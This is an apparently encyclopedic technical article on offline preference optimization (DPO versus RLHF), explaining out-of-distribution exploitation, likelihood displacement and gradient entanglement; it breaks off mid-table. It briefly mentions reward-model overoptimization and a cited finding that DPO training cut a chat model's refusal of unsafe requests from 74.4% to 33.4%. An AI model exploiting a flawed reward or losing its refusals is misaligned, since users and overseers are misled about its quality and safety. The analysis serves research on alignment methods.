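# Out-of-distribution exploitation and likelihood displacement in offline preference optimization

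## How offline preference training works and how it can fail

Offline preference optimization fine-tunes a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. The dataset of judgements is fixed, and the model generates no new text during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the best-known method, DPO, as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning.

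Preference training usually comes late in a model's development. Developers first train a network to predict the next word across a very large body of text. They then train it to reproduce good example responses, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Preference training starts from the SFT model and uses a frozen copy of it, called the reference model, as the baseline for measuring how the model changes.

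DPO is popular and takes little compute, but it can fail in two linked ways. It can raise the probability of responses that appear nowhere in the data and that no rater has judged, and it can make the responses raters preferred less likely. Both can happen while the training loss falls as expected. The consequences can be serious. When Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, used DPO to train a chat model to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

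### Probabilities, pairs and rewards

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of these steps:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, and $y_{<k}$ is the tokens before the $k$-th. Such products shrink fast as responses get longer. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, has a probability of about 0.00003. Researchers therefore work with log probabilities, which add up along the response (to about −10.5 here). For any one prompt, the probabilities of all possible responses sum to one.

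A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred response $y_w$ and a dispreferred response $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"). The rater may be a person or another AI model. To learn from these choices, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward. For two responses to the same prompt, with hidden rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that the rater prefers the first is

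$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If the two rewards are equal, each response wins half the time. A lead of one point gives the better response a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing. The model also has no room for circular preferences, as Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, point out: raters cannot prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

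### The objective and the online route

DPO and the older reinforcement-learning methods start from the same goal, which is to earn a high reward without drifting far from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the price of drift. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the answer depends on which distribution comes first:

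$$\text{Reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \| \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right] \qquad \text{Forward: } \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \| \pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}{\pi_\theta(y|x)}\right]$$

The objective contains reverse KL, which averages over the trained model's responses and grows when that model gives high probability to text that was improbable under the reference model. Forward KL averages over the reference model's responses and grows when the trained model gives low probability to text that the reference model often produces. Song and colleagues centre their analysis on the fact that estimating reverse KL requires fresh samples from the model being trained, while samples from the frozen reference model are enough for forward KL.

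Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the online way to pursue this goal. Developers first fit a reward model $r_\phi$ to the preference pairs by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$. The reward model is often a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Developers then train the language model against it, most often with an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The current model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm subtracts $\beta(\log \pi_\theta - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from each score to penalize drift from the reference model. Each update makes responses that scored above average more likely and those below average less likely. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) explain in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that PPO can use one response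 for several updates, and that it filters out responses once the model has moved too far from the version that wrote them. The weak point is the reward model, which only approximates what raters want. If the language model is optimized too hard against it, true quality falls while the score keeps rising, a problem known as overoptimization.

### From the objective to the DPO loss

DPO does without the separate reward model and without the sampling. The derivation begins with a known result: for any reward function $r$, the objective above has an exact solution,

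$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right)$$

The optimal policy $\pi_r$ multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then divides by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all possible responses, so that the probabilities sum to one. This policy is optimal because, for a given prompt, the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \| \pi_r)$. Training cannot change the first term, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi_\theta$ matches $\pi_r$.

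Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, since the sum runs over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the equation for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the model in training in place of $\pi_r$, and fitting it to the raters' choices by maximum likelihood, gives the DPO loss:

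$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The average is over the pairs in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big)$ is the implicit reward. It is zero for every response at the start of training, positive for responses that have become more likely and negative for those that have become less so. The gradient of the loss pushes the log probability of $y_w$ up and that of $y_l$ down, with a weight of $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$, which is larger for pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly.

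*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) showed that DPO belongs to a family of methods that use the same difference in log ratios and differ only in the convex function they apply to it. DPO uses the logistic loss, IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) uses a squared loss, and SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration) uses a hinge loss.

DPO and RLHF are equivalent at the exact optimum, but real training stops well short of it. The DPO loss contains $\beta$ but no term that measures KL divergence. Tang and colleagues found that, close to the reference model, offline losses penalize the squared difference in log ratios on responses in the dataset, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF acts on responses that the model itself writes. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) also notes that there is no theoretical guarantee that a lower DPO loss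 leads to a higher expected reward.

### Offline or online, on-policy or off-policy

"Offline" and "online" describe the training procedure, while "on-policy" and "off-policy" describe the data, though authors often treat the two pairs of terms as one. Online training draws new responses from the model as it changes, and offline training does not. On-policy responses come from the model being trained, which reinforcement learning calls the "policy", and off-policy responses come from somewhere else.

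The same loss function can be used for online or offline training. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the IPO loss both offline, with responses from a fixed dataset, and online, with responses from the current model.

Offline training can use on-policy or off-policy data. In the original DPO recipe, the reference model generates both responses in each pair and training starts from that model, so the data are on-policy at first. They become off-policy as training changes the model. Many developers reuse public datasets generated by other models, which are off-policy from the first step. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), this mismatch between the data and the model being trained leads to ineffective learning as the model evolves. When the model that generated a dataset was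 unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues reduced the mismatch by fine-tuning their reference model on the preferred responses before running DPO.

Some methods fall between offline and online training. Iterative DPO repeatedly samples a batch of responses from the model, collects preferences on them and trains for a while. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes this as only partly online. Even PPO goes slightly off-policy whenever it reuses a response.

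Papers use "offline" and "off-policy" inconsistently, so readers have to check what each one means. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) classes DPO as off-policy because its dataset is static, while *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) calls both RLHF and DPO "offline" because they learn from fixed preference labels. The second usage is reasonable because, as Tajwar and colleagues stress, the reward model that scores new responses in RLHF was trained on the old preference pairs. Online training in the usual sense therefore adds new responses but not necessarily new human judgements.

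### The two failures

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and the dataset holds one pair, in which the rater preferred A to B. C is an unseen response, meaning it appears in no preference pair for the prompt. The table gives the reference model's probabilities and three invented results of training. It also gives both KL divergences, calculated from the formulas above with natural logarithms.

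| Model | A (preferred) | B (dispreferred) | C (unseen) | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A gains | 0.885 | 0.015 | 0.100 | 0.46 | 1.03 |
| A and C gain | 0.590 | 0.010 | 0.400 | 0.62 | 1.25 |
| Only C gains | 0.295 | 0.005 | 0.700 | 1.18 | 1.82 |

In all three trained models, A is 59 times as likely as B. With the reference model fixed, the DPO loss depends only on this ratio, so with $\beta = 0.1$ it falls from 0.69 to 0.52 in every case.

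The last two rows are examples of out-of-distribution exploitation. Training lowers the loss while moving probability to unseen responses. The dataset contains no information about the quality of these responses, so C might be excellent or terrible. The name follows *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which argued that DPO can find solutions that exploit such responses.

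Only the last row is also a case of likelihood displacement, the term that Razin and colleagues gave to a fall in the log probability of preferred responses during successful training. Formally, let $\theta_{\mathrm{init}}$ and $\theta_{\mathrm{fin}}$ be the parameters before and after training on a dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and suppose that the loss fell, so that $\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\mathrm{fin}}) < \mathcal{L}(\theta_{\mathrm{init}})$. Likelihood displacement occurred if

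$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{fin}}}(y_w|x) \;<\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{init}}}(y_w|x)$$

This is an average, so some preferred responses may become more likely even when displacement occurs overall. The same comparison on a single pair defines displacement for that pair.

Because probabilities sum to one, the two failures are linked in one direction. When A and B both lose probability, C has to gain it. But C can also gain when A does, as in the third row, where B's loss of 0.39 covers both increases. An increase in the preferred response's probability therefore does not prove that the probability of unseen responses is unchanged.

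With real text, this arithmetic may guarantee only a tiny gain. Lowering a response's log probability from −50 to −100 frees almost no probability by itself. But a language model does not store a separate probability for each response, so an update that makes one refusal less likely can do the same to many similar refusals, which together may hold a lot of probability.

Displacement can be harmless. Razin and colleagues call it benign when the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. The last row of the table is harmless if C is a light rewording of A, but if C means the opposite of A, the model now mostly gives the wrong answer. Song and colleagues argue that a fall in the probability of both the preferred and rejected responses can even be desirable, if the dataset holds only mediocre responses and the model generalizes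 from them to a better one.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that some fall in the probability of preferred responses is expected when the reference model has already had SFT on them. If the reference model's outputs follow the same distribution as those responses, the average log ratio of a preferred response equals minus the forward KL, so it starts at zero and can only go negative as the model moves away from the reference. Tajwar and colleagues reply that typical training pipelines do not meet this condition and that preferred responses often lose probability anyway.

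### Three meanings of "out-of-distribution"

Xu and colleagues apply "out-of-distribution" to responses that are absent from the preference data. Song and colleagues use it for responses outside the reference model's support, meaning those it gives zero probability, and other writers include responses that are just very unlikely under that model. The term can also refer to new prompts. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, distinguish "prompt shift", where the prompts differ from those in training, from "response shift", where the prompts are similar but the responses come from another source. They found that DPO's implicit reward and a separately trained reward model picked the preferred response about equally well on data like the training data, but the separate model did better on shifted data in over 90% of the experiments.

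In "out-of-distribution exploitation", the term "out-of-distribution" has the first meaning, and "unseen" is a less ambiguous word for it. A dataset with one pair per prompt contains only two responses to each prompt, so nearly everything a model might write is unseen, including text that the reference model would produce often. This limits what a KL penalty can do. In the example above, moving all of the probability onto C would give a reverse KL of only 2.3, because the reference model already gave C a 10% chance. Moving it all onto a response whose log probability under the reference model was −50 would give a reverse KL of 50.

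## Analysis of the loss: what preference pairs leave undetermined

The DPO loss depends only on the odds between the two responses in each pair, relative to the reference model, so very different policies can have the same loss.

In the next table, A is again preferred to B and C is again unseen, but the reference model is different. The table compares two trained models at $\beta = 0.1$, with each response's implicit reward in brackets.

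| Model | A (preferred) | B (dispreferred) | C (unseen) | DPO loss | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.4 (0) | 0.4 (0) | 0.2 (0) | 0.693 | 0 |
| C unchanged | 0.727 (+0.06) | 0.073 (−0.17) | 0.2 (0) | 0.585 | 0.31 |
| C gains | 0.1 (−0.14) | 0.01 (−0.37) | 0.89 (+0.15) | 0.585 | 1.15 |

In both trained models, A is ten times as likely as B, so A's implicit reward exceeds B's by 0.23 and the loss is $\log(1 + 10^{-0.1}) = 0.585$. In one model, all the probability A gained came from B. In the other, A lost three quarters of its original probability, and the model writes C 89% of the time.

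There are infinitely many such models. If C has probability $u$, then giving A probability $10(1-u)/11$ and B probability $(1-u)/11$ produces the same loss for every $u$ below one. A KL penalty, which the DPO loss lacks, would select one of them, but which one depends on the direction of the KL. Reverse KL is lowest (0.30) when C's probability rises to 0.27, and forward KL is lowest when it stays at 0.2.

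The loss leaves more undetermined as the number of possible responses grows. A prompt with $N$ possible responses has $N - 1$ independent probabilities, and one preference pair fixes only one relation between them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible texts of just 20 tokens. More pairs reduce this freedom only to the extent that they connect more responses. If one pair compares A with B and another compares C with D, the loss fixes the odds within each pair but not how the model divides its probability between the two pairs.

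### Does DPO have more solutions than RLHF?

Xu and colleagues used this freedom to argue that DPO is riskier than RLHF. Their Theorem 4.1 compares two sets of policies. The RLHF set contains every policy that results from exactly fitting a reward model to the dataset and then exactly maximizing the KL-penalized objective. (They label this set "PPO", but the theorem concerns exact optima, not how that algorithm behaves.) The DPO set contains every policy that minimizes the DPO loss on the same data. According to the theorem, the RLHF set is a proper subset of the DPO set, so DPO can also produce policies that RLHF cannot.

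The derivation of DPO implies that DPO's set includes RLHF's. Take a reward model $r$ that minimizes the reward-model loss, and let $\pi_r$ be the optimal policy for it. The implicit reward of $\pi_r$ equals $r$ up to a constant that cancels in every comparison, so the DPO loss of $\pi_r$ equals the reward-model loss of $r$. No policy can have a lower DPO loss, because every policy's implicit reward is a reward function and $r$ already minimizes the loss over reward functions. DPO is therefore still vulnerable to reward-model errors, since if $\pi_r$ exploits a flaw in $r$, it still minimizes the DPO loss.

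To show that DPO has extra solutions, Xu and colleagues gave an example with three responses and one pair:

| | A (preferred) | B (dispreferred) | C (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A possible DPO solution | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| RLHF solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the trained model gives A probability $a$ and B probability $b$, the loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$. This is minimized whenever $b = 0$ and $a > 0$, so DPO allows any split of the probability between A and C that leaves $a$ positive. Under RLHF, C keeps probability zero, because the optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor and C's reference probability is zero.

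The example depends on that zero. A language model computes its next-token probabilities with a softmax function, which gives every token some probability, so every response has a positive probability under the reference model. Once this holds, the two sets coincide. Take any policy $\pi$ that gives every response some probability, and let $r$ be its implicit reward. This reward is finite everywhere, it has the same loss on the preference data as $\pi$ has under DPO, and the RLHF optimum for it is $\pi$ itself. If $\pi$ is as good as possible for DPO, then $r$ is as good as possible for the reward model, and RLHF can produce $\pi$ too. (Solutions with $b = 0$ need an infinite reward gap between A and B under either method, so both can only approach them.)

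Suppose the reference probabilities of A, B and C in the counterexample are changed to 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. With $\beta = 0.1$, RLHF gives C nine times the probability of A, as in the supposedly DPO-only solution, if the reward model scores C only 0.61 points above A. The preference data do not contradict such a reward model, since they do not include C. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a learned reward model may score unseen responses too highly, and their reward model did so in a synthetic task.

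The KL penalty restrains PPO on the responses it generates, but only weakly when the reference model already assigns an unseen response a fairly high probability. For RLHF to make C as likely as A, the reward model must score C above A by $\beta$ times the gap between their log probabilities under the reference model. When the gap is 50 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the reward model must mistakenly score C five points above A, which amounts to predicting that raters would choose C 99% of the time. When the gap is 5, an error of half a point is enough.

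RLHF and DPO still differ in a way the theorem does not capture. In RLHF, a separate network has to learn the mistaken score before the policy can act on it. In DPO, the policy's own probabilities define the implicit reward, so an accidental drift in them changes the final behaviour directly. Which method produces fewer errors depends on how each network generalizes to responses outside its training data, which cannot be determined from the set of minima.

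### The general argument from linear algebra

Rafailov and colleagues, in their 2024 work on overoptimization, extended the argument to whole datasets and to other losses. They describe each preference pair $i$ by a long vector $q_i$ with one entry for every combination of prompt and response. The entry is $+1$ for the preferred response, $-1$ for the dispreferred one and 0 everywhere else. The loss then becomes

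$$\sum_i g\big(\beta\, q_i^\top(\log \pi - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

where $g$ is the convex function that distinguishes DPO from IPO and SLiC. Stacking the vectors gives a matrix $Q$ with one row per pair and one column per possible response. Because it has vastly more columns than rows, there are many directions in which the log probabilities can move without changing any of the products $q_i^\top(\log \pi - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Mathematicians call the set of these directions the null space of $Q$. Movement along them leaves the loss unchanged, as long as the probabilities still sum to one.

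Their Proposition 1 states that infinitely many minima of the loss place probability on unseen responses if two conditions hold:

1. The null space of $Q$ contains a non-zero direction that involves only responses in the dataset.
2. Every prompt has at least one unseen response.

The proof starts from a minimum and makes two changes that leave the loss the same. The first is a move along the direction in condition 1, which lowers the probability of some responses in the dataset. The second moves the freed probability to an unseen response.

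To illustrate the proposition, Rafailov and colleagues use a dataset in which one rater preferred A to B and another preferred B to A, with C unseen. If the reference model treats A and B alike, the loss is lowest when the trained model does so too. The policy (0.5, 0.5, 0) achieves this, and so does (0, 0, 1), which never produces either response that the raters saw. (Strictly, the log ratios at the second policy are undefined, but policies such as (0.001, 0.001, 0.998) reach the minimum exactly.)

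Condition 2 is almost always true of language. Condition 1, taken literally, holds for every dataset of pairs, although Rafailov and colleagues call it "harder" and say that conflicting preferences can satisfy it. Each row of $Q$ contains one $+1$ and one $-1$, so lowering the log probability of every response in the dataset by the same amount changes none of the differences. In the opening example, which has a single pair and no conflicting preferences, the log probabilities of A and B are each 1.98 lower in the second trained model than in the first.

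Conflicting preferences give the loss a minimum that a model can reach. When a pair has a single label, the loss keeps falling as the odds grow but never reaches its lower bound, so the proof, which starts from a minimum, does not apply. However, the freedom exists at every value of the loss, including the values that occur during training.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, introduced IPO and proved that its loss has a unique minimum if the process that generates the pairs can produce every response the reference model can. In that case, the loss stays the same only when the scores of all responses shift equally, and normalizing the probabilities cancels such a shift. With an ordinary finite dataset, the loss also stays the same when only the responses in the pairs shift equally, and this moves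 probability between them and the unseen responses. Changing the shape of $g$ does not prevent this. IPO sets a finite target for the odds between A and B, but it leaves C's probability as undetermined as DPO does.

### Why near-certain preferences weaken the KL constraint

The target that DPO sets for the odds inside a pair can also be extreme. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if raters prefer A to B with probability $p$, the reward of A exceeds that of B by $\log(p/(1-p))$. The optimal policy then multiplies the reference odds of A against B by $(p/(1-p))^{1/\beta}$:

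| Share of raters who prefer A | Factor at $\beta = 1$ | Factor at $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 58 |
| 80% | 4 | about 1 million |
| 95% | 19 | about 6 trillion |
| 100% | infinite | infinite |

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues drew attention to the last row. If the preference is certain, the optimal policy gives B zero probability, however large the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ is. The penalty has less and less effect as preferences approach certainty.

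Few real preferences are certain, but small samples can make them look certain. Suppose 80% of raters would prefer response A to response B. Three judgements of the pair have a 51% chance of all favouring A, and a single judgement always shows a 100% preference for one response. Fitting such data exactly means driving the probability of the dispreferred response to zero.

In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) analyze the DPO loss assuming that no response appears in more than one pair and that the model has a separate parameter for each response. A policy is then a global minimum if the total probability of all dispreferred responses goes to zero while every preferred response keeps a probability above zero, however small. The minima therefore include policies that give nearly all of their probability to unseen responses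 and almost none to the preferred ones. Fisch and colleagues note that raising $\beta$ can slow the approach to such a policy but cannot change where the minima are.

In the opening example with $\beta = 0.1$, A has to become ten billion times as likely as B before the loss falls to 0.095, a ratio far from those in ordinary training. A policy can reach that ratio by giving A nearly all the probability, or by giving A a probability of one in a million and C nearly all the rest.

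The assumptions are only partly realistic. Fisch and colleagues argue that many datasets contain only one or a few judgements per prompt, while the model has billions of parameters, far more than there are pairs. A large model could therefore plausibly fit every label, but it does not have a separate parameter for each response, and this greatly affects what training does.

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) reached a related conclusion about the reference model. It shows that when each prompt has two responses and one label, the minima of the DPO loss do not depend on the reference model for any positive $\beta$. It also points out that nothing in the loss keeps the policy at the reference model, even if that model is already ideal, because the reference model's loss is 0.693 whatever the labels are, and almost any dataset allows a lower value.

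RLHF may have an advantage over DPO when preference labels are one-sided. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observed that reward models trained on such labels should in theory output infinite reward gaps, but in practice they underfit and give finite ones, partly because developers regularize them. A finite reward keeps the KL penalty effective. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

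Fisch and colleagues proposed restoring it by training the policy to reproduce the reward gaps of an explicit reward model. Because those gaps are finite, the probability of the dispreferred response no longer has to go to zero. Their guarantee that the resulting policy maximizes the RLHF objective requires training data that cover every possible pair of responses. On a single pair, the method determines the ratio of B's probability to A's, but not the probability of A itself. If the reward model scored A 0.23 points above B, both trained models in the opening table would fit that gap perfectly. Finite reward gaps therefore address excessive certainty about the pair but do not determine the probabilities of unseen responses.

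### When the model cannot represent the right answer

The arguments so far assume that the policy can assign any probabilities to responses. A real language model cannot, because its responses share parameters. Sharing parameters removes some of this freedom, but it may also exclude the policy that fits the raters' preferences.

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, analysed this case. Statisticians call an estimator misspecified when the truth lies outside the set of answers it can return. Let $r^*$ be the true reward and $\mathcal{R}^\beta$ the set of implicit rewards that the model can express. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, DPO selects

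$$\arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}^\beta}\; \sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{r^*}(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\|\, p_r(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)$$

Here $p_r(y \succ y' \mid x)$ is the Bradley-Terry probability that $y$ beats $y'$ under reward $r$, $n_{x,y,y'}$ is the number of times the dataset compares them, and $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between two win probabilities. If the model can express $r^*$, DPO finds it and the result agrees with RLHF. If it can't, DPO returns the closest approximation, where closeness depends on how often each comparison appears in the dataset.

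Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, so the second is the best. The model has one parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Training starts at $\theta = 0$, where each response has a probability of one third. Making the second response more likely relative to the third also makes the first less likely. Suppose that comparisons between the first and third responses dominate the dataset. Raters usually prefer the first, so DPO raises $\theta$, which also lowers the probability of the best response.

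With $\beta = 1$ and the other comparisons too rare to matter, $\theta$ rises to 1. The probabilities become 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, and the average true reward falls from 2 to 1.85. RLHF with the true reward and the same one-parameter model would move $\theta$ to about −1, which gives the best response a probability of 0.67 and raises the average reward to 2.42. If the other two comparisons are equally common, the dominant one needs to be only about 3.7 times as common as each of them for DPO's initial gradient to move $\theta$ the wrong way.

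This explanation differs from that of Xu and colleagues, who blamed narrow data, as did Song and colleagues in their theory of coverage. In the example of Gopalan and colleagues, DPO makes the policy worse than the reference model even with unlimited, accurately labeled data covering all three pairs.

RLHF does better here because its reward model can represent all three rewards and has enough data on the rare comparisons to learn them. If the dataset contained no comparisons with the second response, the reward model would have to extrapolate its reward. DPO would still cut the response's probability to 0.09, because with shared parameters the loss can determine the probability of an unseen response without any evidence about its quality.

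Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compared the two methods more generally. They assume unlimited data and perfect optimization, and judge each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty. The outcome depends on what each model can represent:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimum | Both methods are optimal | DPO is at least as good as RLHF |
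| Policy cannot | RLHF is at least as good as DPO | Either can win |

The top left cell matches the conclusion that the two sets of solutions coincide when neither model has such limits. DPO can outperform RLHF when the reward model is the weak part. This is a realistic case, as Shi and colleagues cite a system that paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. They also prove that, when only the policy is limited, drawing fresh pairs for DPO during training can fail to close the gap to RLHF.

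They also found that DPO can do worse when data is limited, even if both models can represent the truth. In their construction, the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, a reward model fitted to find such a sparse solution can reduce its error to roughly $k \log d / n$, whereas DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$. Because this is a single, deliberately simple task, the result shows that a gap can arise but not how large it is for language models.

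### Which solutions training reaches

None of these results shows that a real training run ends at a bad solution. The theorems of Xu, Rafailov, Gopalan and their colleagues concern the minima of the loss, and Gopalan and colleagues explicitly set aside gradient steps. Actual runs start at the reference model and stop well short of a minimum. Hu and colleagues attribute the reference model's continued influence in practice to implicit constraints such as early stopping.

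The opening example shows how much the optimization path affects the final policy. If the model has one adjustable score for each response and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, the DPO gradient raises the score of the preferred response A, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves the score of the unseen response C unchanged. Starting from probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 for A, B and C, gradient descent reaches 0.795, 0.079 and 0.126 when the loss is 0.585. A has become more likely and C less likely, although a policy that gives C a probability of 0.89 has the same loss.

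Shared parameters can reverse this outcome. Fisch and colleagues examined a model that ignores word order and has one parameter for each token in its vocabulary. For a single pair of equally long responses that differ in more than one token count, they proved that gradient descent on the DPO loss steadily lowers an upper bound on the preferred response's probability. Both cases use the same loss function and differ only in how the model's parameters link its responses.

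## Analysis of training dynamics: why the preferred response loses probability

A gradient step on one preference pair changes the model's parameters and therefore the probability of every possible response to the prompt. Researchers have worked out these changes for models simple enough to solve. In the simplest of these models, the responses share no parameters.

### One pair and independent scores

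In the model with one adjustable score for each response, $\log \pi(A) - \log \pi(B)$ equals the difference between the scores of the preferred response A and the dispreferred response B. The DPO gradient therefore changes only those two scores, raising A's at some rate $w$ and lowering B's at the same rate. (The rate $w$ is $\beta$ times the weight that DPO gives the pair, and it is always positive.)

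A response's log probability changes by the change in its own score minus the average change over all responses, weighted by their probabilities. That average is $w(\pi_A - \pi_B)$, which gives three rates:

| Response | Rate of change in log probability |
|---|---|
| A (preferred) | $w(1 - \pi_A + \pi_B)$ |
| B (dispreferred) | $-w(1 + \pi_A - \pi_B)$ |
| Any unseen response | $w(\pi_B - \pi_A)$ |

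The first rate is always positive, so the preferred response always gains probability. Unseen responses gain probability only while B is more likely than A, and their probabilities all grow by the same factor.

That gain can be large. Suppose that A, B and a single unseen response C start with probabilities of 0.001, 0.799 and 0.2, as might happen if another model wrote the preferred response. C rises to 0.78 by the time A catches up with B at 0.11, and then declines. So out-of-distribution exploitation can occur, at least for part of training, without shared parameters or likelihood displacement.

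The result for A carries over to responses of many tokens if the model keeps separate scores for every prefix. The upward and downward pushes cancel on any tokens the two responses share at the start. At the first token that differs, the table above applies. After that, the prefixes differ, so training only pushes the preferred response's tokens up. Displacement from a single pair therefore requires parameters shared across prefixes.

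This also limits Rafailov and colleagues' argument about the average log ratio, which *MaPPO* (2025) summarizes as showing that DPO inevitably lowers the probability of preferred responses. In the earlier example with independent scores, the average log ratio falls to −0.47, yet A's probability almost doubles, from 0.4 to 0.795. The argument applies only to the average over the reference model's responses, and the fall can come entirely from B and C.

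### Can DPO change responses it never sees?

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) state a theorem in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that appears to exclude out-of-distribution exploitation. After one gradient step, a response becomes more likely if it wins more of its comparisons than the model implies, becomes less likely if it wins fewer, and keeps exactly the same probability if it never appears in the data. They infer that a policy that starts out poor on unseen responses stays poor on them.

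The independent-score model contradicts the last part unless A and B are equally likely. Kim and colleagues' formula for the change in a response's implicit reward contains only that response's own derivative. It has no term for shared parameters or for normalization, which forces other probabilities to adjust when the changes in A's and B's probabilities do not offset each other.

In Kim and colleagues' own experiment, one step on one pair raised the probability of the preferred response, lowered that of the dispreferred response and barely changed those of unrelated responses. Independent scores would give the same result for long responses, since $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are then both tiny and so is their difference. But a response similar in meaning to the preferred one gained noticeably, and when they took a step on many pairs at once, many preferred responses lost probability. They attribute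 both results to semantic correlation between responses. The theorem is a fair approximation for text unrelated to the pair, but it does not show that DPO leaves unseen responses alone in a language model.

### Gradient entanglement

For a model with shared parameters, write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the preferred and dispreferred log probabilities. DPO moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, show that one small step then changes the two log probabilities by approximately

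$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx c\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big) \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx c\,\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

where $c$ is positive and includes the step size. Each change contains the inner product of the two gradients, which is large when a parameter change that helps one response also helps the other. Yuan and colleagues call this coupling gradient entanglement. There are three possible outcomes:

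| Inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ | Preferred | Dispreferred |
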